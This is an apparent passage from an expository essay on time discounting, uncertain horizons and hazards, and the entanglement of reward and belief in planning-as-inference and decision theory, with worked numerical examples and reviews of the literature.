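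The two set-ups can give different weights for the same horizon prior. Suppose T is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If rewards run through step T, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. If only the reward at step T counts, they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, or 1, 0.6 and 0.4 after rescaling so that d(0) = 1. An agent choosing between a reward of 1 at step 1 and a reward of 2 at step 2 takes the smaller reward if rewards run through step T (0.5 against 0.4), but waits for the larger one if only the reward at step T counts (0.6 against 0.8).

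The two sets of weights agree up to scale only if the hazard rate, P(T = t)/P(T ≥ t), is the same at every step, which makes the prior geometric and the discounting exponential. Under a uniform prior, the weights fall linearly to zero if rewards run until T. If only the last step gives a reward, every step up to the latest possible end has the same weight, so there is no discounting before that point. *On Solving a Stochastic Shortest-Path Markov Decision Process as Probabilistic Inference* (2021) is an example of the second case, with a uniform prior over T and a single cost at the end.

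Hyperbolic weights, 1/(1 + kt), can represent a belief about T only if rewards run until T. They cannot be rescaled into the probabilities P(T = t) because their sum over an endless future is infinite. They do form a valid survival function, but the expected lifetime is infinite.

### A constant hazard of unknown size

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed how a hyperbola can arise from uncertainty about risk. Suppose the agent knows that the hazard rate h is constant, so that rewards last until time t with probability e^(−ht), but not how large h is. Its prior over h is an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low hazards are more probable than high ones. The survival function is the average of e^(−ht) under this prior:

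S(t) = ∫ (1/k)·e^(−h/k) · e^(−ht) dh = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs over all hazards from zero up. With k = 0.5 per day, the agent thinks that rewards have a 17% chance of lasting ten days. If it were certain that the hazard was 0.5, it would put this chance at 0.7%. Most of the difference comes from the possibility that the hazard is very low.

The same averaging affects loans. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of a creditor who should charge interest in line with the borrower's risk of default. Suppose a default wipes out the whole loan, and the creditor's prior over the yearly hazard is exponential with a mean of 5%. To break even, the creditor needs about 4.9% a year on a one-year loan but only 3.5% on a twenty-year loan, because a borrower who goes twenty years without defaulting was probably a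 safe one.

Sozou's method works with any prior over the hazard. Fedus and colleagues consider problems in which the hazard is drawn at random at the start and then stays fixed. They prove that every policy's expected total reward equals its discounted value in the same problem without the hazard, if the discount function is the survival function averaged over the prior.

We can also start from a discount function and ask whether uncertainty about a constant hazard could have produced it. This is possible if the function is a mixture of exponentials. Tan and colleagues give the exact condition, which Sergei Bernstein proved in 1928. A function d with d(0) = 1 is such a mixture if and only if it is continuous, has derivatives of every order at all t > 0, and satisfies

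(−1)ⁿ · d⁽ⁿ⁾(t) ≥ 0 for all t > 0 and n = 0, 1, 2, …

where d⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative. The weights must never be negative, they must never rise, their fall must never speed up, and so on through all the derivatives. The generalised hyperbola 1/(1 + kt)^m passes and corresponds to a gamma distribution over hazards. Tan and colleagues also list exp(−at^b) for every positive a and b, but this is right only if b is at most 1. With b = 2, for example, the curve starts flat and then falls faster and faster, so its second derivative is negative at first. The constant horizon fails because of its sudden drop.

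In discrete time, quasi-hyperbolic weights are also a mixture. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, they describe an agent that believes there is a 30% chance that rewards will stop right after the current step, and a 70% chance that they instead have a 10% chance of stopping after each step.

The overall hazard of such a mixture can't rise over time, because the high-hazard cases tend to end first. This makes it a poor model of human death, whose hazard rises with age after childhood. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, therefore combines ageing with *frailty*, an unknown personal level of risk. Each year that a person survives is evidence that her frailty is low. If this evidence lowers her estimated hazard by more than ageing raises it, the hazard she expects falls. In a simple version, her hazard at time t is z(1 + gt), and her prior over her frailty z is exponential with mean k. The hazard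 she expects then falls throughout her life as long as g is no larger than k.

### Updating the prior or restoring it

Once rewards have lasted until step s, the agent can rule out every earlier end. Conditioning on this divides the probability of each remaining possibility by S(s), so a reward dated t now has the weight

w(s, t) = S(t)/S(s)

The divisor is the same for every date, which is all that the characterisation theorem requires. An agent that updates its horizon prior therefore uses dated discounting and is time-consistent, whatever its prior. If the agent instead restores its original prior at every step, its weights are S(t − s). This is sliding discounting, which is time-inconsistent unless the survival function is exponential.

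Toussaint and Storkey's inference already includes this update. To evaluate an action at step t, they weight each possible remaining length n by P(T = t + n) and divide by the probability that the problem lasts at least until t. A geometric prior gives the same weights at every step, so an exponential agent doesn't need to know how long it has been running, but an agent with any other prior does.

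Halevy proves a more general result about a person who is impatient as well as mortal. This person decides how fast to consume a stock that may vanish at any moment, or that she may not live to finish. She multiplies the updated survival probability by a second weight, for pure impatience, that depends only on the delay. Her plans are consistent if and only if this second weight is exponential, whatever the hazard.

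If her rate of pure impatience is ρ, her total discount rate at date t is ρ + h(t). A falling hazard makes her less patient about the next few days than about the same number of days next year. She can therefore answer the questions about $100 and $110 as many people do, without changing her mind about either pair.

The table shows the weights on the present and the next two steps for three survival functions, at the start and after the agent has updated. An agent that restores its prior keeps the starting weights.

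| Survival function | Starting weights | Steps survived | Updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + t) | 1, 0.50, 0.33 | 10 | 1, 0.92, 0.85 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.9 | 1, 0.63, 0.57 | 1 | 1, 0.90, 0.81 |
| Known lifetime of five steps | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1, 1, 0 |

The hyperbolic weights produced a reversal between a reward of 10 at time 10 and a reward of 15 at time 12. If the weights come from Sozou's prior, an agent that updates this prior initially expects a hazard of 1 per step. By time 10 its estimate has fallen to 1/11, and it gives a reward two steps away a weight of 11/13, so it compares 10 with 12.7 and keeps waiting. The agent that restores its prior still expects a hazard of 1, even after ten steps in which nothing went wrong, so it compares 10 with 5 and takes the 10.

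Quasi-hyperbolic weights become exponential after a single step, because surviving that step rules out the 30% chance of an immediate end. Suppose the agent can have 10 at step 1 or 12 at step 2. At the start it values these at 6.3 and 6.8, so it plans to wait. If it updates on having survived to step 1, the values become 10 and 10.8, and it still waits. If it restores its prior instead, the 30% risk returns and the values become 10 and 7.6, so it takes the 10. On this interpretation, present bias is the agent's repeated expectation of an immediate end, even though it has survived every earlier step.

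With a known lifetime, updating only shortens the time left. The constant-horizon agent instead behaves as if it always had five steps left to live. A horizon of two steps, renewed at every step, made an agent wait forever for the growing reward. If that agent had known from the start that it would live for exactly two steps, it would have claimed the reward of 2/3 at the second step.

An agent that treats its lifetime as known cannot plan if it outlives that lifetime. If it was certain that it would stop at step 5 but reaches step 6, it would have to divide by S(6), which is zero. A designer can avoid this by assigning a nonzero probability of survival to every step the agent might reach.

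An agent that discounts by 1/(1 + kt) and restores its prior assumes one lasting hazard when it plans and a series of unrelated hazards when it replans. Restoring the prior makes sense if chance draws a new hazard at every step, because surviving so far then gives the agent no information about the next step. But in that case the agent should have discounted exponentially from the start. With Sozou's prior, it would survive any single step with probability 1/(1 + k), and t steps with probability 1/(1 + k)^t.

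Updating helps only if the mixture represents uncertainty about something the agent can learn about as time passes. The government in Ekeland and Lazrak's model already knows the discount rates that make up its mixture, so it learns nothing about them from year to year, and its plans remain inconsistent. Halevy notes the same contrast between Sozou's model and one by Martin Weitzman, in which the discount rate is constant but unknown. Weitzman's formula looks like Sozou's, but his model leads to inconsistent choices.

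### Reversals that follow from learning

An agent that learns only that rewards are still available has no reason to reverse its preferences. Its choice matters only if the rewards last until the earlier date, and it took this into account when it first compared them. In the example with 10 and 15, the later reward is worth 1.27 times the earlier one at every moment up to time 10. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, therefore overstate the effect when they claim that, because its estimate of the hazard falls, Sozou's agent should become more determined to wait as the dates approach. But they are right that Sozou's model can't explain why people change their minds. It explains only why people treat near and distant pairs of rewards differently.

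Their own explanation is that rewards may come early. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later, and crows may eat the fruit at any time. Either bush might also ripen early. Part of the blackberries' appeal is the long period in which they might ripen early, and that period shrinks with every hour that passes without ripe fruit.

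For example, suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and should ripen by hour 10, and the blackberries are worth 12.5 and should ripen by hour 20. Each bush has a 4% chance of ripening in each hour before its deadline, which adds up to 40% for the raspberries and 80% for the blackberries. The crows arrive at a rate of 5% an hour. At the start, the expected value is 6.8 for the raspberries and 7.2 for the blackberries, so the bird chooses the blackberries. If nothing has ripened by hour 5, the bird is almost indifferent. If nothing has ripened just before hour 10, the expected value is 10 for the raspberries and 9.1 for the blackberries, so the bird switches to the raspberries.

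The bird discounts exponentially and gains by switching, so it would not want to bind itself in advance to the blackberries, even though the switch looks like present bias. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that, under fairly broad conditions, the preference can change only in this direction. Some conditions are needed because if the raspberries might ripen early in some period and the blackberries couldn't, a period without ripe fruit would be bad news about the raspberries alone and would make them less attractive.

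Other kinds of news can also justify a change of mind. A woman who plans to retire at 62 may keep working if she learns at 61 that she is in excellent health, because she can now expect to draw a larger pension for more years. She appears to abandon her plan only if we describe it as a date instead of a complete policy.

Dasgupta and Maskin also use their model to explain irrational reversals. They suppose that animals can judge the size of a reward and its likely date, but not its chance of coming early. Evolution then gives animals urges that suit typical rewards. If a reward can't come early, the urge to switch is a mistake, and the animal is dynamically inconsistent.

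They compare this with experiments on pigeons by Howard Rachlin, Leonard Green and George Ainslie in the 1970s. A pigeon chose between a small, early portion of food and a large, late one, at fixed delays, and could switch before the early portion arrived. It could also peck a key that disabled switching. Many pigeons that chose the large portion later switched to the small one, while few switched the other way. Hardly any used the disabling key at first. Most of the pigeons that eventually used it regularly had often switched before, and many of them then got the large portion.

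Dasgupta and Maskin take this to mean that the birds' urges suited uncertain rewards, and that the birds learned to block those urges in the laboratory. The results fit the model, but they were decades old when Dasgupta and Maskin built it, so they do not test it independently. Dasgupta and Maskin also find it puzzling that the birds learned to block the urge instead of losing it. They suggest examining the decisions that different species typically face, since the model allows some species to show no reversals.

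Demand for commitment separates the two cases, because an agent wants to remove its later options only if it expects to make a mistake. Halevy points to experiments by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Arijit Mukherji in which this demand was quite limited. As before, we would also see this if people were inconsistent but naive.

### What people expect when they wait

If Sozou's account is true of people, their impatience should depend on what they expect to happen while they wait. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* splits the account into two assumptions. One is that people's estimate of the probability of getting a reward falls hyperbolically with the delay. The other is that they value the reward at its size times this probability, with no further discount for the wait itself. The first could be true without the second. Cavatorta and Groom (2019),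 for instance, model doubt about a promise as an addition to pure time preference that makes the overall discount rate fall with the waiting time.

The best-known experiment on trust and waiting is *Rational Snacking* (2013), by Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin. They gave 28 children aged three to five poor art supplies and promised to fetch better ones. The experimenter kept such promises to half of the children and returned to the other half with only an apology. Each child then got a marshmallow and could have a second by leaving the first uneaten for 15 minutes. Children who had met the reliable experimenter waited an average of 12 minutes, and nine of the 14 lasted the full time. The others waited an average of three minutes, and only one lasted the full time.

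The effect is large, but the sample is small, and broken promises may also upset children or make them less willing to cooperate. A later study by Laura Michaelson and Yuko Munakata, *Trust Matters* (2016), avoids part of this problem because the children only watched how an adult treated somebody else. They still waited longer if the adult had been trustworthy. Both studies show that expectations affect waiting, but not that they account for all of it, since even a child with complete trust might find waiting unpleasant.

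People may also be unsure when a reward will come, as in the blackbird's case. Suppose a bus arrives after either one minute or thirty, with equal probability. At first the expected wait is 15.5 minutes, but after two minutes without a bus, the traveller knows 28 remain and may sensibly start walking. If the bus were equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten minutes, the expected wait would shrink as time passed, so she should keep waiting.

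In *Decision Makers Calibrate Behavioral Persistence on the Basis of Time-Interval Experience* (2012), Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable tested whether people respond to this difference. Their subjects waited for small payments and could give up at any time to move on to the next one. They learned from experience how long the delays tended to be. Subjects whose delays had a definite upper limit kept waiting longer than those whose delays were mostly short, with a few very long ones. Giving up partway looks like a failure of self-control, but it was more profitable for the second group. The experiment shows that people can learn when to stop waiting, but it used delays of seconds, over which ordinary time preference should hardly matter.

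Luhmann and Bixter (2014), in *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize "Irrational" Temporal Preferences*, likewise attribute apparently irrational choices to the hazards people perceive. But about half the students in Halevy's 2015 experiment changed their answers about the same two dates, which updating on survival alone can't explain.

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson offer an explanation in *Myopia and Discounting* (2017) that does predict changes of mind. Their agents are perfectly patient and face no risk of losing the reward, but they can't foresee exactly how much they will enjoy it. They form a noisy estimate and, being Bayesian, pull it towards what they would expect of a typical reward. If the typical value is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, the average estimate is the true value times

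D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

where α is the variance of the noise per unit of delay divided by the variance of true values. This is a hyperbola again, but it slides, because the noise depends on how far away the reward is now. With α = 1, an agent that relies only on fresh estimates will on average value the rewards of 10 and 15 just as the sliding hyperbolic agent did, and so it usually reverses its preference.

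In this case the agent loses by reversing, but it can't know that. Its later estimates are more accurate than its earlier ones, so on average it does better to follow them and has no wish to commit itself. Commitment choices can therefore test the account. When commitment was free, most of the subjects who scheduled work for Augenblick and colleagues favoured their advance choice. If better foresight had been the only reason they changed their minds, they should have favoured the later one.

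## How reward and belief become entangled

Exact planning as inference gives each path the weight p(path) × exp(r(path)/λ), where p is the agent's belief about paths and r is the path's total reward, and chooses paths in proportion to their weights. Behaviour depends only on this product, so any positive factor can move between belief and reward without changing what the agent does. For any positive function f of the path, an agent with belief p and reward r takes each path as often as an agent whose belief is proportional to p·f and whose reward is r − λ ln f. Reward and belief are therefore *entangled*, meaning that different pairs of them produce the same behaviour.

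### What can be exchanged

With equal priors, λ = 1 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the agent took the three paths with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. An agent with these probabilities as its priors and no rewards behaves the same way. An agent whose habits favour staying in bed, with priors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, also behaves this way if its rewards are 3.79, 1.69 and 0.

In a longer problem with deterministic dynamics, the exchange works one step at a time. The second agent's prior is the set of action probabilities π(a | s) that the soft Bellman equation gives for the first agent, and its rewards are all zero. Levine uses the exchange in the other direction. He assumes a uniform prior over actions and points out that this loses no generality, because the reward can absorb any other prior.

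Changing the temperature separates the two agents. The log-odds of path i against path j are

ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) + (rᵢ − rⱼ)/λ

and λ affects only the second term. At λ = 0.5 the agent with rewards takes its best path 87% of the time, while the one without rewards still takes it 66.5% of the time. An observer can't usually set an agent's temperature, but doubling every reward has the same effect, and an experimenter who pays in money can do that. Adding a bonus b to one path doesn't help, because it raises that path's log-odds by b/λ for both agents.

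A single piece of evidence doesn't distinguish the agents either, because it multiplies each path's weight by the probability of the evidence on that path, wherever the rest of the weight came from. Repeated experience can distinguish them if the factor is part of their beliefs about chance events, since the observed frequencies will differ from what those beliefs predict. But if the factor is part of an agent's beliefs about its own actions, experience confirms those beliefs. For example, an agent that expects to take the best path two times in three does take it that often.

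A modeller can also rule out some exchanges of reward for belief by requiring the agent's transition probabilities to be the true ones. The modeller then can't redescribe the woman who likes pizza as someone who thinks the oven never fails, but can still redescribe her as someone with a habit of ordering pizza.

### A gamble that looks better than it is

When outcomes depend on chance, exact inference moves reward into the planner's beliefs about chance. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1, or a gamble that pays 3 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 0.3 on average. At λ = 1 the weights are

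- sure option: e¹ = 2.72
- gamble: 0.1 × e³ + 0.9 × e⁰ = 2.01 + 0.90 = 2.91

so with equal priors the agent gambles 52% of the time. Winning contributes 2.01 of the gamble's 2.91. Given that it gambles and that things go well, the planner's probability of winning is therefore 0.69, up from 0.10.

The inference itself is valid. If many people took this gamble and each was satisfied with probability proportional to exp(reward), 69% of the satisfied people would be winners. But an agent that hasn't gambled yet hasn't observed that it is satisfied, so it can't use satisfaction as evidence that it will win.

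Working backwards, exact inference uses the recursion

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + λ ln E[exp(V(s′)/λ)]

where Q is the value of an action. One very good outcome can dominate the average inside the logarithm, even if it is unlikely. Levine explains the result as the behaviour of an agent that believes it can influence the dynamics, at a price. The second term equals the largest possible value of

(expected V under q) − λ · KL(q, p)

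over all distributions q that the agent might put in place of the true odds p. For the gamble, raising the chance of winning to 0.69 brings the expected reward to 2.07 and costs 1.00. That leaves 1.07, slightly more than the sure 1.

Lower temperatures make this worse. At λ = 0.5 the agent gambles 85% of the time and gives itself a 98% chance of winning. Low temperature, which represented strong motivation earlier, also makes the agent reckless under exact inference. Raising the temperature weakens the bias but also makes the agent's choices more random. The agent takes the sure option most often at λ ≈ 2, and even then only 55% of the time.

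### Holding the odds fixed

The usual repair is to let inference change the policy and nothing else. Levine restricts the candidate distributions to those that combine some policy with the true transition probabilities. The best of these maximises expected reward minus λ times the policy's KL divergence from the action prior, and the recursion becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

with V given by the soft Bellman equation as before. The average over outcomes now comes before the exponential. The gamble's weight drops to e^0.3 = 1.35, and the agent takes the sure option 67% of the time at λ = 1 and 80% of the time at λ = 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, it always does.

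Levine finds it slightly unsatisfying to fix the dynamics by hand, but shows that doing so amounts to structured variational inference, in which the approximation has a prescribed form. This approximation is deliberately poor. If we treat exp(r) as the probability of success up to a constant, the exact log-probability of success here is 1.03, while the restricted family reaches only 0.71. The difference of 0.32 measures how much the exact posterior relies on luck that the agent can't bring about. A designer who judged planners by how closely they matched the exact posterior would therefore favor a planner that gambles.

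The planning correction of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues doesn't restore the odds on its own. Their planning inference scores a policy by λ ln E[exp(R/λ)], where λ is the temperature. (In their notation, λ multiplies the reward, so it is the reciprocal of the temperature, and their risk-neutral limit is an infinite temperature.) At a temperature of 1, this score still favors the gamble by 1.07 to 1, and they treat this risk-seeking as a feature. Nuijten and colleagues derive ordinary expected reward from the same correction, but their derivation also requires the planner's beliefs about the dynamics to match the true dynamics.

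*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* avoids the problem by inferring whole policies, with each policy's log-probability equal to its expected reward, up to a constant. The method therefore averages over chance outcomes before exponentiating. For a single choice, this gives the same probabilities as Levine's repair, but the two differ when an agent can return to a state. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the problem, while another gives no reward and returns the agent to the same choice half the time. With λ = 1, inference over policies takes the first action with probability 0.73, whatever the chance of returning. A planner that gets a bonus for random actions takes it with probability 0.55, because it can collect the bonus again after every return. If the planner averages over a uniform prior, as in the soft Bellman equation, the probability is 0.65.

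The algorithm that carries out the inference can reintroduce the distortion. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* estimates the posterior with a set of simulated agents, repeatedly copying those that do well. In one test, the agent started beside a swamp worth −5 and diagonally across from a goal worth 5, and half of all moves went astray. The safe choice was to step away from the swamp. The method mostly found this policy when all the simulated agents shared the same random movement errors. When each had its own errors, the method often chose to head straight towards the goal, presumably because it copied agents that had merely been lucky.

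*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) rejects the optimality variable. Its introduction calls the exponential a "peculiar and arbitrary choice" that researchers accepted because it was mathematically convenient. The paper proposes using the probability that the best policy would visit a given state and take a given action, where the uncertainty is about how the environment works. If the agent knows the gamble's odds, the probability that gambling is best is zero. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the odds are 50%, that probability is 0.2. These probabilities are ordinary beliefs, with no reward mixed into them.

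Distorted beliefs need not lead to distorted choices. Toussaint and Storkey's method makes the probability of success proportional to the reward itself. If the rewards are divided by 3, the sure option succeeds with probability 1/3 and the gamble with probability 0.1, so a planner that maximises the probability of success takes the sure option. Yet if the planner conditions on gambling and succeeding, it becomes certain that the gamble was won. The distorted choices come from ranking the options by an exponential of the reward.

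### Wanting a longer life

Conditioning on success also changes beliefs about the horizon. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that rewards will last one step or two, and each step gives a reward of 1. At λ = 1, conditioning on success raises the probability of the two-step horizon to e²/(e + e²), or 73%. If each step gives a reward of −1 instead, that probability falls to 27%.

This belief depends on where the modeller puts the zero of the reward scale. Subtracting a positive constant c from every reward doesn't change the belief when all paths have the same length, because it multiplies all their weights by the same number. When the horizon is unknown, it lowers the weights of longer lives more than those of shorter ones. If c is 1 in the example, every reward becomes zero and the probability of the longer life goes back to 50%.

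With a geometric prior, the distortion has no upper limit. Suppose rewards continue after each step with probability 0.9, which gives an expected life of ten steps. A reward of 0.05 per step raises that expectation to about 18.6 steps. If the reward is more than about 0.105 per step, the weight added by reward grows with the length of life faster than the prior probability falls, so the weights sum to infinity and no posterior exists.

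An agent with such beliefs is too patient. Suppose it can take 2 now, or wait and get 3 at the next step if rewards last until then, which has a probability of 50%. Waiting is worth only 1.5 on average, but the planner gives it a weight of 0.5 × e⁰ + 0.5 × e³ = 10.5, compared with e² = 7.4 for taking the 2. Given that it waits and succeeds, the planner's probability that rewards last rises to 95%.

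Levine's way of adding a discount factor gives different results under the two methods. He gives every action a probability 1 − γ of leading to a final state with no reward, and multiplies the other transition probabilities by γ. If these probabilities are held fixed, the next state's value V becomes γ·E[V], as it should under discounting. Exact inference instead gives λ ln(γ·E[exp(V/λ)] + 1 − γ). With γ = 0.5, V = 3 and λ = 1, the result is 1.5 with fixed probabilities and 2.36 under exact inference.

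The remedy is again to keep the probabilities out of the inference. Linzner and Koeppl take their discount weights from the horizon prior itself, so planning for more reward doesn't change the probability that rewards will last. They also shift all rewards below zero, which doesn't change the ranking of policies in their set-up because it lowers every policy's discounted value equally. An agent should still update its horizon prior when it survives a step, because it has observed its survival.

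### A reversal under exponential discounting

A planner can leave out the horizon and multiply each reward by its discount weight before exponentiating. When outcomes are random, this creates a new kind of time inconsistency that even exponential discounting doesn't prevent.

Suppose the agent again chooses between a sure 1 and a 10% chance of 3, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. When the choice is one step away, the rewards are discounted to 0.5 and 1.5. The weights are then e^0.5 = 1.65 for the sure option and 0.1 × e^1.5 + 0.9 = 1.35 for the gamble, so the agent plans to take the sure option. When the agent reaches the choice, the weights are 2.72 and 2.91, so the gamble ranks higher.

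Rescaling the weights acts like changing the temperature, so the agent evaluates the distant choice at a temperature of 2 and the immediate one at a temperature of 1. It prefers the gamble only at temperatures below 1.07, and therefore only when the choice is immediate. When outcomes depend on chance, rescaling changes the agent's attitude to risk and so can change its ranking of plans. Strotz's result still holds, because it concerns agents that rank plans by a weighted sum of expected rewards. For the agent described here, however, sliding and dated exponential discounting are no longer equivalent.

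| How the agent scores plans | One step ahead (sure, gamble) | On arrival (sure, gamble) | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts inside the exponent, measured from now | 1.65, 1.35 | 2.72, 2.91 | No |
| Discounts inside the exponent, keeping the original weights | 1.65, 1.35 | 1.65, 1.35 | Yes |
| Discounts outside the logarithm | 0.50, 0.53 | 1.00, 1.07 | Yes |
| Expected reward | 0.50, 0.15 | 1.00, 0.30 | Yes |

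Control theorists had met this problem before. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* notes that exact inference without discounting maximises the same quantity as *risk-sensitive control*, which exponentiates total reward to make an agent seek or avoid risk. Kun-Jen Chung and Matthew Sobel analysed the discounted version in 1987 and found that the best action can depend on the date as well as the state. It can do so for an agent that keeps its original weights, as in the table's second row, because later rewards count for less and less inside the exponent and the agent gradually becomes neutral about risk.

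Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed the third row's approach in 1995 for a class of economic control problems. Their agent computes λ ln E[exp(V/λ)] and then discounts the result, so it applies the same rule at every date. This removes the inconsistency but not the optimism, and with these numbers the agent consistently prefers the gamble. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues leave discounting out and remark that time-varying rewards can easily absorb it. That is right for a single plan and for an agent that keeps the original dates when it replans, but an agent that counts time from zero again at each replanning will still show the reversal.

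### The older problem in decision theory

Decision theorists met the exchange of belief and reward long before planning as inference. They study choices between bets whose payoff depends on the *state*, here meaning some fact about the world that the agent is unsure of. If utility may also depend on the state, the value of a bet is the sum over states of

μ(s) · u(s, x)

where μ(s) is the agent's probability for state s and u(s, x) is the utility of receiving x in that state. Replace μ by any other positive probabilities ν and multiply each u(s, x) by μ(s)/ν(s), and the agent ranks all bets exactly as before. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) shows this for two states, and *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) for a more general model in which an added axiom is needed to make the probabilities unique. In planning as inference exp(r/λ) takes the place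 of utility, so a factor that multiplies utility here is one that adds to reward there.

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed. She privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year, and money would mean more to her if he did, because they could spend it together. Suppose it would mean three times as much. A dollar paid if he recovers then counts for 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and a dollar paid if he doesn't counts for 0.9. She will therefore bet on his recovery at odds of one to three, just as someone would who thinks recovery is 25% likely and values money equally either way.

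The standard response is to assume that utility doesn't depend on the state. Leonard Savage, who built the classic theory on this assumption, admitted to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he would live with it until something better turned up. An agent's choices can't show that the assumption is true, even when they fit it. The woman's bets fit it perfectly, but interpreting them this way attributes the wrong belief to her. *The shape of incomplete preferences* therefore calls the assumption "ultimately arbitrary and untestable".

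Some theorists reply that the choice between the two descriptions makes no difference, since both predict the same bets. But Tsakas points out that we often want to know people's beliefs for reasons other than predicting their bets. An investor who asks an expert about house prices wants to know what the expert thinks will happen, not whether the expert will buy a house.

Tsakas also shows how suitable bets can reveal the belief. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting a placebo, and his wife thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery to 30%. To find out what chance she gives him on the placebo, the researcher asks her to bet on which treatment he got, once assuming that he has recovered and once assuming that he hasn't. In either case she has no further stake in the answer, so her bets reveal her probabilities. These are 25% for the placebo if he recovered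 and 56.25% if he didn't. They average to the known 50% only if she gives recovery an overall probability of 20%. Bayes' rule then gives 0.25 × 0.2/0.5 = 10% for recovery on the placebo. Choices still can't test the method's assumption that she doesn't care about the treatment once she knows the outcome, but the researcher can pick the question so that this is plausible.

Herman Rubin gave a general version of the problem in 1987. He showed that an agent that satisfies weak axioms about rational choice acts as if it were adding up state-dependent utilities. The axioms don't determine how to split each term of the sum into a probability and a utility, so consistency of choice isn't enough to separate the two. Rubin's result doesn't show that the agent lacks beliefs, or that reports and conditional bets like those in the drug trial are useless.

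The *complete class theorem*, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, states that, under technical conditions, every admissible decision rule minimises expected loss for some prior, or is a limit of rules that do. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. The prior comes from the geometry of the problem. If we plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its losses in the different states, an admissible rule lies on the lower edge of the resulting set, and the slope of the edge gives the relative weights that the prior assigns to the states.

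These weights depend on the units of loss in each state. Suppose they are 25% and 75%. If we treat losses in the first state as three times as large, the same rule now corresponds to a prior of 10% and 90%, the same two numbers as for the woman's bets. The theorem takes the loss function as given and shows only that the agent acts as if it had some prior. It covers only rules that no other rule beats, so it does not show that suitable priors make any behaviour optimal, though writers on active inference sometimes cite it for that claim.

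Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the mathematics in the 1960s, allows a more limited exchange. Agents in this theory rank propositions instead of bets. The value of "A or B", for incompatible A and B, is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities. Bolker showed that the ranking stays the same if we replace each probability P and value V by

P′ = P · (cV + d)

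V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d)

provided that ad − bc is positive, cV + d is positive for every proposition, and the new probabilities add up to 1.

The three paths have equal probabilities and values of 2, 1 and 0. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = d = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17 and the values become 1.33, 1 and 0. Both before and after this change, "the best or the worst path" is as good as the middle one. The probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 cannot be obtained this way, because they require a factor that grows exponentially with V, whereas cV + d changes by equal amounts as V goes from 0 to 1 to 2. Ranking mixtures of outcomes therefore rules out some exchanges between probability and value but allows others. If the agent's values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be zero and the probabilities are unique.

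### Whether desires are beliefs

Gershman (2019) argues in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* that rewriting reward as belief may not explain anything. Active inference sets the utility of an outcome equal to its log prior probability. But bad outcomes can be very probable. A person born into poverty, for example, may have good reason to expect to go without basic goods. The theory therefore also has to claim that evolution has given us a prior under which harmful states are improbable. Gershman says that as long as theorists may choose the prior to match the utilities, planning as inference is a "notational variant of Bayesian decision theory".

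One reply is that notation can matter for computation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that every new method of approximate inference becomes a possible planning algorithm, and that the same model can be used to find a policy and to infer rewards from behaviour. Gershman accepts that different approximations, or different mechanisms in the brain, could lead to different predictions. Defenders can also point out that active inference assigns value to information. Gershman answers that decision theory can include information gain as a utility, and that a reward maximiser often seeks information anyway.

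The gamble shows a clearer difference, because a planner that conditions on success takes risks that a maximiser of expected reward would refuse. A critic can still say that the planner maximises expected utility, with exp(R/λ) as its utility. This renaming objection is strongest against a theory that fits its priors to each new behaviour, and weaker against one that measures the prior in one task and uses it to predict choices in another.

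Some advocates of *predictive processing*, the view that the brain works mainly by predicting its inputs, hold that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry, and therefore expects to press. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that this loses a distinction psychologists need between beliefs, which should change to fit the world, and desires, which are satisfied when the world changes to fit them.

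Their main argument concerns precision, here the weight of a prediction relative to incoming evidence. Suppose a man reaches for a mug because he predicts, falsely at first, that his hand is already on it. For the prediction to move his hand instead of being revised, his brain has to give less weight to the evidence that the hand is still at his side. Yet people can watch their hands while reaching and correct the movement if something disturbs it, so one state can't easily represent both where the hand is and where it should be.

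Yon and colleagues add that people addicted to a drug may feel compelled to take it while expecting no pleasure from it, and that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to do things they believe have no effect. They also report the philosopher Colin Klein's 2018 objection that predictions lack the motivational force of desires unless the brain comes equipped with an implausible number of very specific predictions. Defenders answer that the brain can adjust precision flexibly from moment to moment. That may explain how a prediction comes to drive action, but the argument about reaching is directed at this same adjustment.

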